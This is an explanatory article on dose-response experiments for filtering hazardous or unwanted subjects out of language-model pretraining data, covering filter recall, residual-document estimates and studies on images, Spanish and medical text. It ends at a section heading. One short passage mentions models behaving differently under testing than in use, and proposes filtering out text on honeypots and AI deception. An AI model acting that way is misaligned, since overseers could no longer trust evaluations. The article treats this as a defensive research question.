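# Curve shapes and safe residual levels in data-filtering experiments on language models

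## What a filtering dose-response experiment is

A filtering dose-response experiment measures how an AI model's knowledge of a subject changes with the amount of text on that subject in its training data. The term "dose-response" comes from toxicology, where researchers give groups of animals different amounts of a substance and plot the effect against the amount. Developers who try to remove a subject from the training data nearly always leave some text on it behind, so they need to know what happens to a model's knowledge as that amount shrinks towards zero.

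### Pretraining and filters

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. A program runs through a very large body of text, the corpus, which is split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. A model trained on many articles about malaria gets better at predicting sentences about malaria, partly by storing which parasite causes the disease.

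A content filter is meant to remove documents on a particular subject, called the target documents, from a language model's training data, which should reduce what the model knows about that subject. Developers usually use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for how likely it is to belong to the subject. They pick a cut-off and remove every document that scores above it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at the AI company Anthropic for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

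Running a classifier over a whole corpus costs money, so some teams run a cheaper filter first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, and only documents with at least two of those terms go on to the classifier. According to EleutherAI's blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist had about 6,000 terms, and roughly 90% of the more than 400 million documents passed without going to the classifier.

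Filters miss documents for several reasons. Lowering the cut-off raises a filter's recall, the share of all target documents that it catches, but also removes more harmless text, so the cut-off is a compromise. A keyword list misses documents that describe the same thing in other words or in a language the list doesn't cover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the web's many languages among the difficulties of filtering at scale, along with cost, errors, and the fact that whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

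Classifiers also learn from examples that may not resemble the documents they have to filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. The classifier that scored highest on this artificial set performed disappointingly on the real corpus. When they added it to their filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering.

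Target text can also appear inside documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents. A few of those documents contained stray French sentences, and the model learned some basic French. A filter that works on whole documents can only prevent this by removing a lot of good English text.

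Residual documents are the target documents that the filter misses and the model therefore trains on. Suppose one in a thousand documents in a corpus of 400 million is a target document. A filter with 99% recall would still leave 4,000 of them, and the developer would not know which ones. Even a perfect list of documents on the subject might not be enough. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, point out that refined filters still only estimate which data teach the subject, so a model can still learn it from what remains.

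### Why anyone would want an ignorant model

The most common reason is that developers worry a capable model could help a novice make a biological weapon. They can train the model to refuse, but if they release the weights openly, anyone can train the refusal away. O'Brien and colleagues report that this usually takes no more than a few hundred steps. They hypothesised that knowledge a model never acquired would be much harder to bring out.

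Some companies already filter hazardous knowledge out of their pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an openly released model, which mentions filtering for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare results.

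In these experiments, ignorance means a lack of knowledge in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use a passage pasted into its prompt.

A different motive comes from proposals to build AI without models of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked safety researchers to put more effort into such systems. Their main argument is that people can check the work of these systems more easily. For example, if a system designs a city's mass transit network without any information about what people approve of, a design that looks good to human judges probably is good. With that information, the system may produce a good design or one that merely suits the judges. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They also argue that manipulating people is much easier with a good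 psychological model of them, and that a bug is more likely to have the worst possible results in a system that contains detailed information about human preferences.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a similar training scheme called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it reasons only about those subjects. Such a model could solve protein folding, but according to Hubinger it could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans.

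Other proposals would withhold knowledge of AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to use information about itself or its surroundings, which lets it produce different outputs in tests than in ordinary use. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text on evaluation methods, such as honeypots, the traps that testers set for a misbehaving model. Chen and colleagues suggest similar filtering for research papers that describe ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage.

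Filtering information about humans out of training data is much harder than filtering out information about pathogens. Dangerous virology is a tiny part of the web, while nearly everything on the web comes from people and much of it is about them. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. They also write that, to the extent that modelling humans is a bad idea, "it is best to not do it at all". Whether modelling humans very little would be almost as good depends on the shape of a dose-response curve.

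### How the experiment works

The researchers choose a subject and sort a corpus into target documents and everything else. From these they build several corpora that differ only in the dose, which is the amount of target material left in. One corpus might keep all of the target documents, another a tenth, another a hundredth, and another none. They train the same model from scratch on each corpus, with the same settings, and give every model the same test. The test result is the response, and they plot it against the dose.

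In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on an image generator. The target documents were unsafe pictures, and the response was a behaviour, the share of generated images that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, mostly under prompts written to provoke such images. When unsafe pictures made up 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6% of a corpus of about eight million pictures, the share was 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% respectively.

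It is hard to make corpora that differ only in the dose. Friedrich and colleagues had to duplicate unsafe images to reach doses of 5% and 9.6%, so repetition increased along with the dose. Removing documents also shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues therefore drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their filtered models on some text twice.

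The dose also needs a unit, which can be a count of documents, a share of the corpus, or a number of exposures, meaning occasions on which the model trains on a text that states a given fact. One of these can change while another stays the same. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a corpus of one million instead of eight million, their share of the corpus was eight times higher, and the response rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

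Researchers can set the dose in two ways. They can move the classifier's cut-off, as Rathi and Radford did when they removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. This imitates what a developer does, but it also changes how much non-target text remains, and nobody knows exactly how much target text is left. Researchers can also remove all the target text they can find and put back a known amount. This varies only the target text, but documents put back at random may differ from those a real filter misses, which tend to be odd and indirect.

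Two of the models are reference points. One is the unfiltered baseline, which is trained on the full corpus. Its response indicates how much a model of this size can learn about the subject. Without it, a low score might only mean that the model is small. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on multiple-choice questions, even without filtering, that the test could not detect any effect of filtering.

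The zero-dose control trains on a corpus with, as nearly as possible, no target documents. Its response is the floor. The floor is rarely zero, because a model can guess, and because knowledge of neighbouring subjects helps with some questions. In the image experiment it was 16.6%. With both anchors in hand, the knowledge that a filtered model retains is

(response − floor) ÷ (baseline response − floor),

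which is 1 for the unfiltered baseline and 0 for the zero-dose control.

### Loss, accuracy, chance and seeds

The response in language experiments is usually a loss or an accuracy. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 3 for one twentieth. Researchers average this over many tokens. Higher loss on target text means less knowledge of the subject, so loss and test scores move in opposite directions when knowledge changes.

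Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The chance level is the accuracy expected from pure guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. Chen and colleagues reported that their filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which reduces the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The remaining 5.8 points could come from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary chemistry and biology, so a model trained on no hazardous documents might still score above chance. Distinguishing between these sources would require a zero-dose control.

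Loss reflects small changes that accuracy does not. A model may raise the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 15% and still choose a wrong one. The accuracy of small models can stay near chance, so Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on the correct answers.

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the documents. Two runs that differ only in seed produce slightly different models, so chance can also affect the measured response. Friedrich and colleagues used one seed for all their main corpora, so those runs don't show how much results vary between seeds. They then repeated three of the doses with another seed and got rates within 0.4 percentage points of the originals. Going from 0% to 1.2% unsafe pictures had raised the response by about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain that increase.

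### Four shapes the curve could take

The table contains invented numbers for four possible curves. The response is the percentage of knowledge retained, with the unfiltered baseline at 100 and the zero-dose control at 0.

| Target documents left in | Straight line | Steepest near zero | S-shape | Flat, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 84 | 90 | 47 |
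| 10% | 10 | 56 | 21 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 47 | 6 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 32 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the curve is a straight line, a developer who removes 99% of the target documents also removes 99% of the knowledge. Each missed document adds the same amount of knowledge, so the developer can decide how much more filtering is worth doing.

The curve that is steepest near zero is unfavorable for filtering. Documents on a subject tend to repeat one another, so a few may be enough to teach most of what the rest contain. In the table, removing the first half of the target documents lowers the model's score by 16 points, while removing the last 1% lowers it by 32. Better filtering helps only slowly, since a filter that missed one document in a thousand would still leave 18 points on the same curve.

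If the curve is S-shaped, the safe residual level depends on where the steep part lies. Such a curve could arise if a model needs several exposures to a fact before learning it. Here the steep part is around 20%, so a residual level of 1% is well below it and the model retains almost none of the knowledge. If the steep part were around 0.5%, the same filter would leave a model that retains about 80% of the knowledge.

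The flat curve has a threshold, a dose above zero below which the response does not differ from the floor. In the table, the threshold is 5%. Filtering further below it has no effect, and the developer could say that the model lacks the knowledge even though some target documents remain. Of the four shapes, only this one would make that claim strictly true, and the developer would have to know the threshold for that particular model and corpus.

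The shapes are hard to tell apart at low doses. Suppose the unfiltered baseline gets 50% on a four-option test and the zero-dose control gets 25%. At a dose of 1%, the straight line predicts 25.25%, the S-shape 25.08%, the flat curve 25% and the steep curve 33%. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck in the answers alone typically shifts a score by more than a percentage point. A developer who measures 25% after removing 99% of the documents can therefore rule out a curve as steep as that one, but cannot tell which of the other three applies.

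## Estimating how many target documents remain

A developer who filters a real corpus can't count the target documents that the filter missed, so they have to estimate how many remain, either from the filter's recall or by checking a sample of the documents it kept.

### From recall to a number of documents

Suppose a corpus has N documents, a share p of them are target documents, and the filter has recall r. The number of residual documents is

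N × p × (1 − r).

With 400 million documents, of which 1% are target documents, a filter with 98% recall leaves 400,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 80,000.

The 1% is realistic for hazardous biology. The keyword blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues flagged 8.42% of their web documents. A language model labelled about 75,000 of the flagged documents and classified roughly 11% as target documents. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 1% of the corpus, or 4 million documents. The true number is higher if the blocklist missed many target documents.

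The result is very sensitive to recall. At 99% recall, 40,000 documents would remain, compared with 120,000 at 97% and 400,000 at 90%. A developer who misestimates recall by a few percentage points can misestimate the dose by a factor of five.

### Why recall on a test set may not hold on the corpus

Developers usually measure recall on a test set of documents that people or a language model have already labelled. They also measure precision, the share of flagged documents that are target documents. O'Brien and colleagues report 44.02% precision and 98.21% recall for their keyword blocklist alone. They give no matching figures where they describe the hazardous-biology classifier that forms the second stage of their filter. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mistakenly attribute the blocklist's figures, rounded to 44% and 98%, to the classifier.

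The 98% is also weak evidence of how well the blocklist catches web pages. About 90% of the 10,809 target documents in the test set were scientific papers or language-model rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles, and the blocklist's terms came from papers in the same collection. The other 1,027 were web pages, but O'Brien and colleagues had drawn them from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. This is consistent with the published figures, since recall was 98.02% without the web pages, and adding 1,027 documents that are always caught raises it to exactly 98.21%. Nobody measured how many target web pages the blocklist misses. It flags a document only if two listed terms appear, so it would miss a news story that explains a method but uses just one.

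The blocklist's precision changed between the test set and the web corpus. Target documents made up 36% of the test set but only about 1% of the corpus, so the corpus had far more harmless documents per target document that the blocklist could flag by mistake. If the language model's labels are right, precision on the corpus was about 11%, a quarter of the published figure.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' performance on the real corpus, because labelling so much text is hard. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models scored near chance on questions about hazardous biology. That may be good evidence about those models, but it uses their scores to infer how many target documents remained. Plotting scores against remaining documents requires measuring the two separately.

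A better test set is a random sample of the corpus itself. Glarou and Jaggi, who filtered out medical text, had a language model label 50,000 randomly chosen documents and set some aside for testing. Their filter removed 99% of the medical documents in the test set, at a precision of 45%, but this required removing a fifth of all the text in the corpus. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, the filter would have missed 15% of the medical documents.

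Random samples work less well for rare subjects. If 1% of documents are target documents, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. If the filter catches 98 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so there could be anywhere from 10,000 to 280,000 residual documents.

### Auditing the documents that the filter kept

The developer can also sample the filtered corpus directly instead of estimating the filter's recall. An auditor checks documents drawn at random from those the filter kept. If a sample of 10,000 contains no target documents, the developer can estimate an upper limit on the number left in the whole filtered corpus.

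Let q be the share of target documents in the filtered corpus. One random document is harmless with probability 1 − q, so n random documents are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q. So

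q ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a random sample of n documents contains no target documents, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the fraction that remain in the corpus. For a sample of 10,000, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 120,000 documents in a filtered corpus of roughly 400 million. If more than 120,000 target documents remained, at least 95% of such samples would have contained at least one.

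The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, and warns against concluding from zero cases that the drug never causes the effect. The 3 is for 95% confidence; for 99% it becomes 4.6, which raises the bound to 184,000 documents.

An auditor could therefore find no target documents in a sample even if the 80,000 from the first calculation remained. A sample of 10,000 would then contain two on average, but about 13% of samples would contain none. If the auditor did find two, the best estimate of the number remaining would be 80,000, with an upper bound of about 250,000.

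Showing that far fewer documents remain requires a much larger sample. A hundred documents in 400 million is one in 4 million, so to show with 95% confidence that no more than a hundred remain, an auditor would have to check 3 × 4 million = 12 million documents and find nothing. At a minute per document, that is about a hundred years of full-time work for one person. To rule out a single remaining document with the same confidence, the auditor would have to check 95% of the corpus.

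Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. They call the share of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some of them came to favor samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In a corpus of 400 million documents, two percentage points is 8 million documents, twice the number of target documents in the example before filtering. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may contain no relevant documents, which gives a misleading impression of perfect recall.

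### Errors by whoever checks the sample

The rule of three assumes that the auditor recognises every target document. Glarou and Jaggi compared their language model's labels with their own on 300 documents, and the model had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 0.89 means that both are at least 80%. An auditor with 80% recall misses one target document in five and has in effect checked only 8,000 documents, which raises the bound from 120,000 to 150,000.

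False alarms are a bigger problem. If the auditor wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms along with the two real target documents. Someone then has to check the flagged documents by hand, and even careful people may disagree about which ones belong to the subject, just as image-safety classifiers disagree about which pictures are unsafe.

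If a developer trains a filter on labels from a language model and then uses the same model to audit what the filter kept, a document that the model wrongly considers harmless may pass both the filter and the audit. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) raises a similar problem with human reviewers in legal cases. If they know or can guess a document's earlier label, there is no limit to how wrong the estimate can be. Reviewers who audit a filtered corpus know that the filter passed everything they see, so the developer could mix in some removed documents without telling them which are which.

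A developer can also estimate the number of missed documents by running several different filters and counting the target documents that only one filter caught and those that two caught. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals repeatedly. If many documents were caught only once, there are probably many that no filter caught. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested a method of this kind in simulated document reviews, where it worked well as a signal for when to stop searching. But documents that are hard for every filter to recognise don't appear in these counts, so the estimate is likely to be too low for a subject with many of them.

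### How error in the dose changes the curve

Suppose models learn nothing about a subject from fewer than 50,000 documents and a great deal from more. Several developers each filter a corpus and estimate that 40,000 target documents remain, but the true numbers range from 20,000 to 80,000. Some of their models will have learned the subject, so the average response at an estimated dose of 40,000 lies well above the floor. At an estimated dose of 80,000, some of the true doses are below 50,000, which pulls the average down. A plot of all these results against estimated dose therefore shows a gentle slope instead of a sharp step.

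Researchers who study air pollution know this effect well. *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds* describes simulated populations in which fine particles were harmful only above a known concentration. The more error the researchers added to the measured exposure, the less often a statistical test detected the threshold. The estimates of the threshold and of the strength of the particles' effect were both too low.

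Some toxicologists take straight-line results in human studies as evidence that a varied population has no threshold. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* argues that errors in measuring exposure would flatten the curve anyway, even if the measurements were too high as often as too low. Defenders of the no-threshold view answer that smoothing methods have found thresholds despite very large errors. So a smooth curve from badly measured doses is weak evidence against a threshold, and how weak depends on the size of the errors.

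Within a single experiment, the estimated dose is often off by the same proportion for every model. If the researchers overestimate the dose by half at every point, the curve keeps its shape but the threshold appears at too high a dose.

Target documents that a filter missed can make a threshold appear where there is none. Suppose researchers filter a corpus, believe that it is clean, and put back 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 target documents. If the filter missed 80,000, the true doses are 80,000, 81,000, 90,000 and 180,000. The first three are so close together that the models will score almost the same, even if every document adds an equal amount of knowledge. The researchers would see a flat stretch followed by a rise, and might conclude that 10,000 documents are harmless. Their zero-dose control would have learned from 80,000 documents, so the measured floor would also be too high.

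### Missed documents and random documents

Even an exact count might not be enough, because experiments usually put back randomly chosen target documents, while a real filter misses the ones it found hard to recognise. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and mislabelled a chosen share of the Spanish stories as if a filter had missed them. Rathi and Radford imitated worse classifiers by flipping labels at random.

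Target documents with low scores may teach a model less than random ones, because a document can score low when it mentions the subject only in passing. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of all documents, while their document classifier labeled only 18% of documents as medical. Most of the documents that a document filter would keep therefore contain a little medical text. Whether these are residual documents depends on how much medical text a document must contain to count as one. A document count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a textbook chapter.

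The model may also learn more from the documents a filter misses than from those it catches. A plain-language explanation without technical terms could pass a keyword filter and be easier to learn from than a research paper. A filter that misses one page will also miss exact copies of it, so the model may be trained on the same facts many times.

Misses can also concentrate on one part of the subject. In the example, 80,000 documents missed at random would be about 2% of the documents on every topic. A filter would also leave 80,000 documents if it missed every document on one topic that makes up 2% of the subject and caught everything else. The model might then know that topic as well as the unfiltered baseline does, but its score on a test of the whole subject would hardly differ from the random case.

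There is little evidence on which of these effects is larger. Shilov and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real classifier's errors, removing the Wikipedia articles that an automatic topic classifier had labelled as biology, but they did not compare the biology text it missed with an equal amount of randomly chosen biology text. Researchers could make that comparison by labelling part of a corpus very carefully, running an ordinary filter over it, and training two models, one given the target documents that the filter missed and the other given the same number of target documents chosen at random.

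Shilov and colleagues trained models with increasing amounts of target text and plotted the loss, so they could look up how much target text would produce any given loss. They used the plot to judge a different technique, which confines knowledge of a subject to one part of a model. For filtering, they assumed that missed text has its full effect, which is true by construction when the misses are artificial. With a real filter, researchers could look up the filtered model's loss on the same kind of plot. If 80,000 missed documents had the effect of 20,000 random ones, 20,000 would be the right dose when reading a curve made with random documents.

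## Experiments in which the response falls smoothly

Four groups of researchers have measured responses that fall gradually as the dose shrinks, with no visible threshold. Each group used a different kind of data: unsafe pictures, Spanish stories, medical text or trivia questions. All four found that the response changes fastest towards the low end of the doses they compared, which resembles the curve that is steepest near zero. But the lowest doses most of them tested were well above what a good filter leaves behind, so their results are weaker evidence about the last few target documents than they first appear.

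### Unsafe pictures

In their experiment on unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator with 1.2 billion weights on each of seven corpora. The training pictures came from other image generators. A safety classifier flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million as unsafe, in nine categories such as nudity, violence and weapons. Each trained model generated pictures for 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 adversarial ones designed to provoke unsafe output. The measured response was a behaviour rather than factual knowledge, so the experiment bears only indirectly on what a language model knows.

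| Corpus | Pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures removed | 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Original | 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Unsafe pictures duplicated | 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Unsafe pictures duplicated further | 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random part of the original | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
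| Smaller random part | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| All unsafe pictures, fewer safe ones | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Among the four corpora of about eight million pictures, the response rose most steeply at the lowest doses. From 0% to 1.2%, each extra percentage point of unsafe pictures added 3.3 points to the share of unsafe outputs. From 1.2% to 5% it added 1.3 points, and from 5% to 9.6% it added only 0.2. The flattening at the top may be partly due to the design, because the unsafe pictures at the two highest doses were mostly duplicates, and a model probably learns less from duplicates than from new pictures. With 829,000 different unsafe pictures, the response might have kept rising and the curve might have been straighter.

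Friedrich and colleagues later trained a model at a dose of 0.6%, by leaving half of the unsafe pictures in, and compared it with the others on 4,000 of the prompts. The unsafe share was 15.6% at a dose of 0%, 18.4% at 0.6% and 20.0% at 1.2%, so the first 0.6% added 2.7 points and the second added 1.6. Below 1.2%, a straight line fits about as well as a curve that gets steeper towards zero. With 4,000 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could easily produce the difference between 2.7 and 1.6.

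A filter with only 50% recall would also have left a dose of 0.6%. A better filter would leave fewer pictures, but no corpus had a dose between 0% and 0.6%. Friedrich and colleagues titled their paper *No Safe Dose*, but they trained no model near 0.1%, so they could not have seen a threshold there.

The zero-dose control may not have been free of unsafe pictures either. Three other safety classifiers checked the pictures that the first had passed, and at least two of the three flagged about 80,000 of them, or 1.0% of the corpus. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only the pictures that passed all four classifiers, which removed another 14.7%, the unsafe share of outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Perhaps some of the 80,000 were unsafe, and the curve continues downwards below the nominal 0%. But models trained at 0% with different seeds differed by more than three points, so the drop could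 also be chance.

The smaller corpora help separate the effect of the number of unsafe pictures from the effect of their share. Every model trained on 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so it went through a corpus of eight million about three times and one of one million about 26 times. At a share of 1.2%, both models had about 310,000 exposures to unsafe pictures, although the smaller corpus contained an eighth as many different ones. Their responses were 20.6% and 21.5%, a difference that chance could explain. At a share of 9.6%, 96,000 unsafe pictures in a small corpus had almost the same effect as 829,000, mostly duplicates, in a large one. The exception was the corpus of 100,000 pictures, with a response of 23.5%, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in such a small corpus.

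In these runs, the share of unsafe pictures and the number of exposures to them still rise together. To separate the two, Friedrich and colleagues trained the 0.6% model for twice as long, which doubled its exposures without changing the share. The response only rose from 18.4% to 18.8%, and they concluded that the share matters and the number of exposures does not. After the longer training, the model had seen unsafe pictures as many times as the 1.2% model had after normal training, but its response was about one percentage point lower. This fits their conclusion, but it is a single run, and a one-point gap could be due to chance.

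A higher dose increased the unsafe share only under adversarial prompts, from 18.3% at a dose of 0% to 29.2% at 9.6%. For the 1,000 ordinary prompts, the models generated 12 unsafe pictures at a dose of 0%, 9 at 1.2%, 10 at 5% and 5 at 9.6%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen no increase and might have concluded that unsafe training pictures are harmless.

Changing other parts of the system moved the floor but had little effect on how much the dose raised the response. The image generator reads its prompts through a text encoder, a separate network that turns words into numbers. With the encoder CLIP, the response rose from 14.7% at a dose of 0% to 18.5% at 1.2%. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to suppress unsafe concepts, it rose from 9.6% to 13.0%. SafeCLIP lowered the floor, but the same unsafe pictures still added between three and four points. Training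 on 1.5 million real photographs raised the floor to 23.1%, even though the same classifier had checked them.

The curve became much closer to a straight line after Friedrich and colleagues trained each model further on about 3,000 attractive and harmless pictures. Unsafe outputs became more common at every dose: 25.3% at 0%, 26.6% at 1.2%, 29.9% at 5% and 32.2% at 9.6%. The first 1.2% of unsafe pictures now raised the rate by 1.3 points instead of 4.

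The curve also differed between kinds of picture. More than three quarters of the increase in nudity came with the first 1.2% of unsafe pictures, compared with less than a quarter of the increase in violence. The overall curve is a sum of nine such curves, so a different mix of prompts would have changed its shape.

### Spanish stories

In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a small dose had a much sharper effect. Their largest model had 64 million weights, and the corpus held 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of their machine translations into Spanish. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when a simulated filter missed even a few Spanish stories. At 99% recall, the filter left about 7 million Spanish tokens, and the model trained on the filtered corpus predicted Spanish better than the zero-dose control.

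Spanish is an unusually repetitive subject. Every story uses the same grammar and many of the same simple words, so a small sample contains much of what a model could learn from the rest. A subject made up of thousands of separate facts might produce a less steep curve, because a model learns little about one fact from a document about another.

Loss also exaggerates the first steps of learning. A model that has never trained on Spanish gives Spanish words tiny probabilities, so its loss is very high. From a few stories it learns which words are common, and its loss falls a long way before it can write a sensible sentence. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2. In their main comparison, they partly corrected for this by adjusting each token's overall probability once training was finished. Loss still fell quickly,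 so word frequencies alone don't explain the fall.

To make losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into an equivalent dose, the amount of Spanish text that would give an ordinary model the same loss. They used their plot of loss against target text as the calibration curve. The ordinary models in that plot were all trained on the full set of English stories, plus increasing amounts of Spanish.

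A loss usually lies between those of two ordinary models, so they drew a straight line between the two. If the two models trained on d₁ and d₂ tokens and had losses L₁ and L₂, a model with loss L has an equivalent dose of

d₁ + (d₂ − d₁) × (L₁ − L) ÷ (L₁ − L₂).

Suppose an ordinary model trained on 500,000 Spanish tokens has a loss of 5.0, and one trained on 1.5 million has a loss of 4.0. A model with a loss of 4.6 is 40% of the way from the first loss to the second, so its equivalent dose is 900,000 tokens.

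Shilov and colleagues used this curve to judge a technique in which stories labelled as Spanish can change only a small reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Stories that the filter missed can change any weight, but in practice they mostly changed the reserved ones too. In one run, the filter missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. With the reserved weights set to zero, the model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the method had removed more than 99% of the effect of the missed text. Filtering alone would need a recall of about 99.87% to get the same result.

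This kind of measurement works better where the curve is steep, even though a steep curve is bad for filtering. Where the loss changes quickly with the dose, a small error in the loss shifts the equivalent dose only slightly, but on a flat part of the curve the same error could shift it by millions of tokens. The curve also has to come from models of the same size with the same English text, since a difference in either could change the loss. Even then, two models with equal loss may have learned different things, because one might predict common words well while the other is slightly better at predicting many words.

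Other experiments found that small amounts of target text can have large effects when a model trains on them last. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest filtered model further on research papers from PubMed, a medical database. After 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline did. Part of this improvement probably came from practice with the style of research papers, which the baseline didn't get.

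*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a similar test with the programming language Rust. After a model with 7 billion weights trained on a corpus without Rust code, 17.6% of its attempts at Rust programs compiled, meaning they were valid code. It then trained on 500 million tokens from the unfiltered corpus, only some of which were Rust, and the share rose to 37.4%, compared with 41.1% for a model trained only on unfiltered data. However, the filtered model had already learned other programming languages, so it may only have needed to learn how Rust differs from them. A model trained on the same amount of Rust early on, mixed with the rest of its data, might learn less from it.

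### Medical text with wrong labels

Rathi and Radford approached the question from the filter's side, by making a good filter worse. Their best classifier labels each token as medical or not and agrees with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. They flipped a chosen share of its labels at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training data and some harmless ones dropped out. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

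1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The last term is there because flipping a wrong label makes it right. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

For each error rate they trained several models, with up to 521 million weights, and measured the loss on medical text. They converted this loss into computing power, much as Shilov and colleagues converted theirs into tokens. If an unfiltered model can match a filtered model's loss on medical text with a hundredth of the computing power, the filter has slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 100. In their main experiments, with models of 1.8 billion weights, filtering out medical tokens slowed learning by a factor of more than 7,000, and filtering out whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30.

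The slowdown fell along a power law as the error rate rose, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by the same factor. In a hypothetical case where that factor is four, a slowdown of 100 at an error rate of 11% falls to 25 at 22% and about 6 at 44%. The first 11 points of extra error remove three quarters of the benefit, and the next 22 points remove much less. In the real experiment too, small increases in error did the most harm when the error rate was low and hardly mattered once it was high.

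This resembles a dose-response curve that is steepest near zero, but it starts at an error rate of 11%, so it doesn't cover the last 1%. The power law can't hold all the way down to an error rate of zero, where it would imply an infinite slowdown, as if no amount of ordinary text taught the model anything about predicting medical sentences. The curve has to level off somewhere below 11%, but the experiment can't show where.

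Random flips also remove harmless text, which makes the model slightly worse at everything, including medicine. This offsets some of the effect of the missed medical tokens, so those tokens alone may do more harm than the curve suggests. The reference labels also contain mistakes, so some of the 11% may be cases where the classifier was right.

Rathi and Radford found the same general pattern with real errors. They filtered the corpus with six classifiers of increasing quality, each set to remove 20% of all tokens, and the better classifiers made better filters. They also varied when filtering began, and waiting until 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. A model trained this way has seen 40% of the usual amount of medical text, but it saw all of it early, so later training can overwrite some of what it learned.

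### Trivia questions

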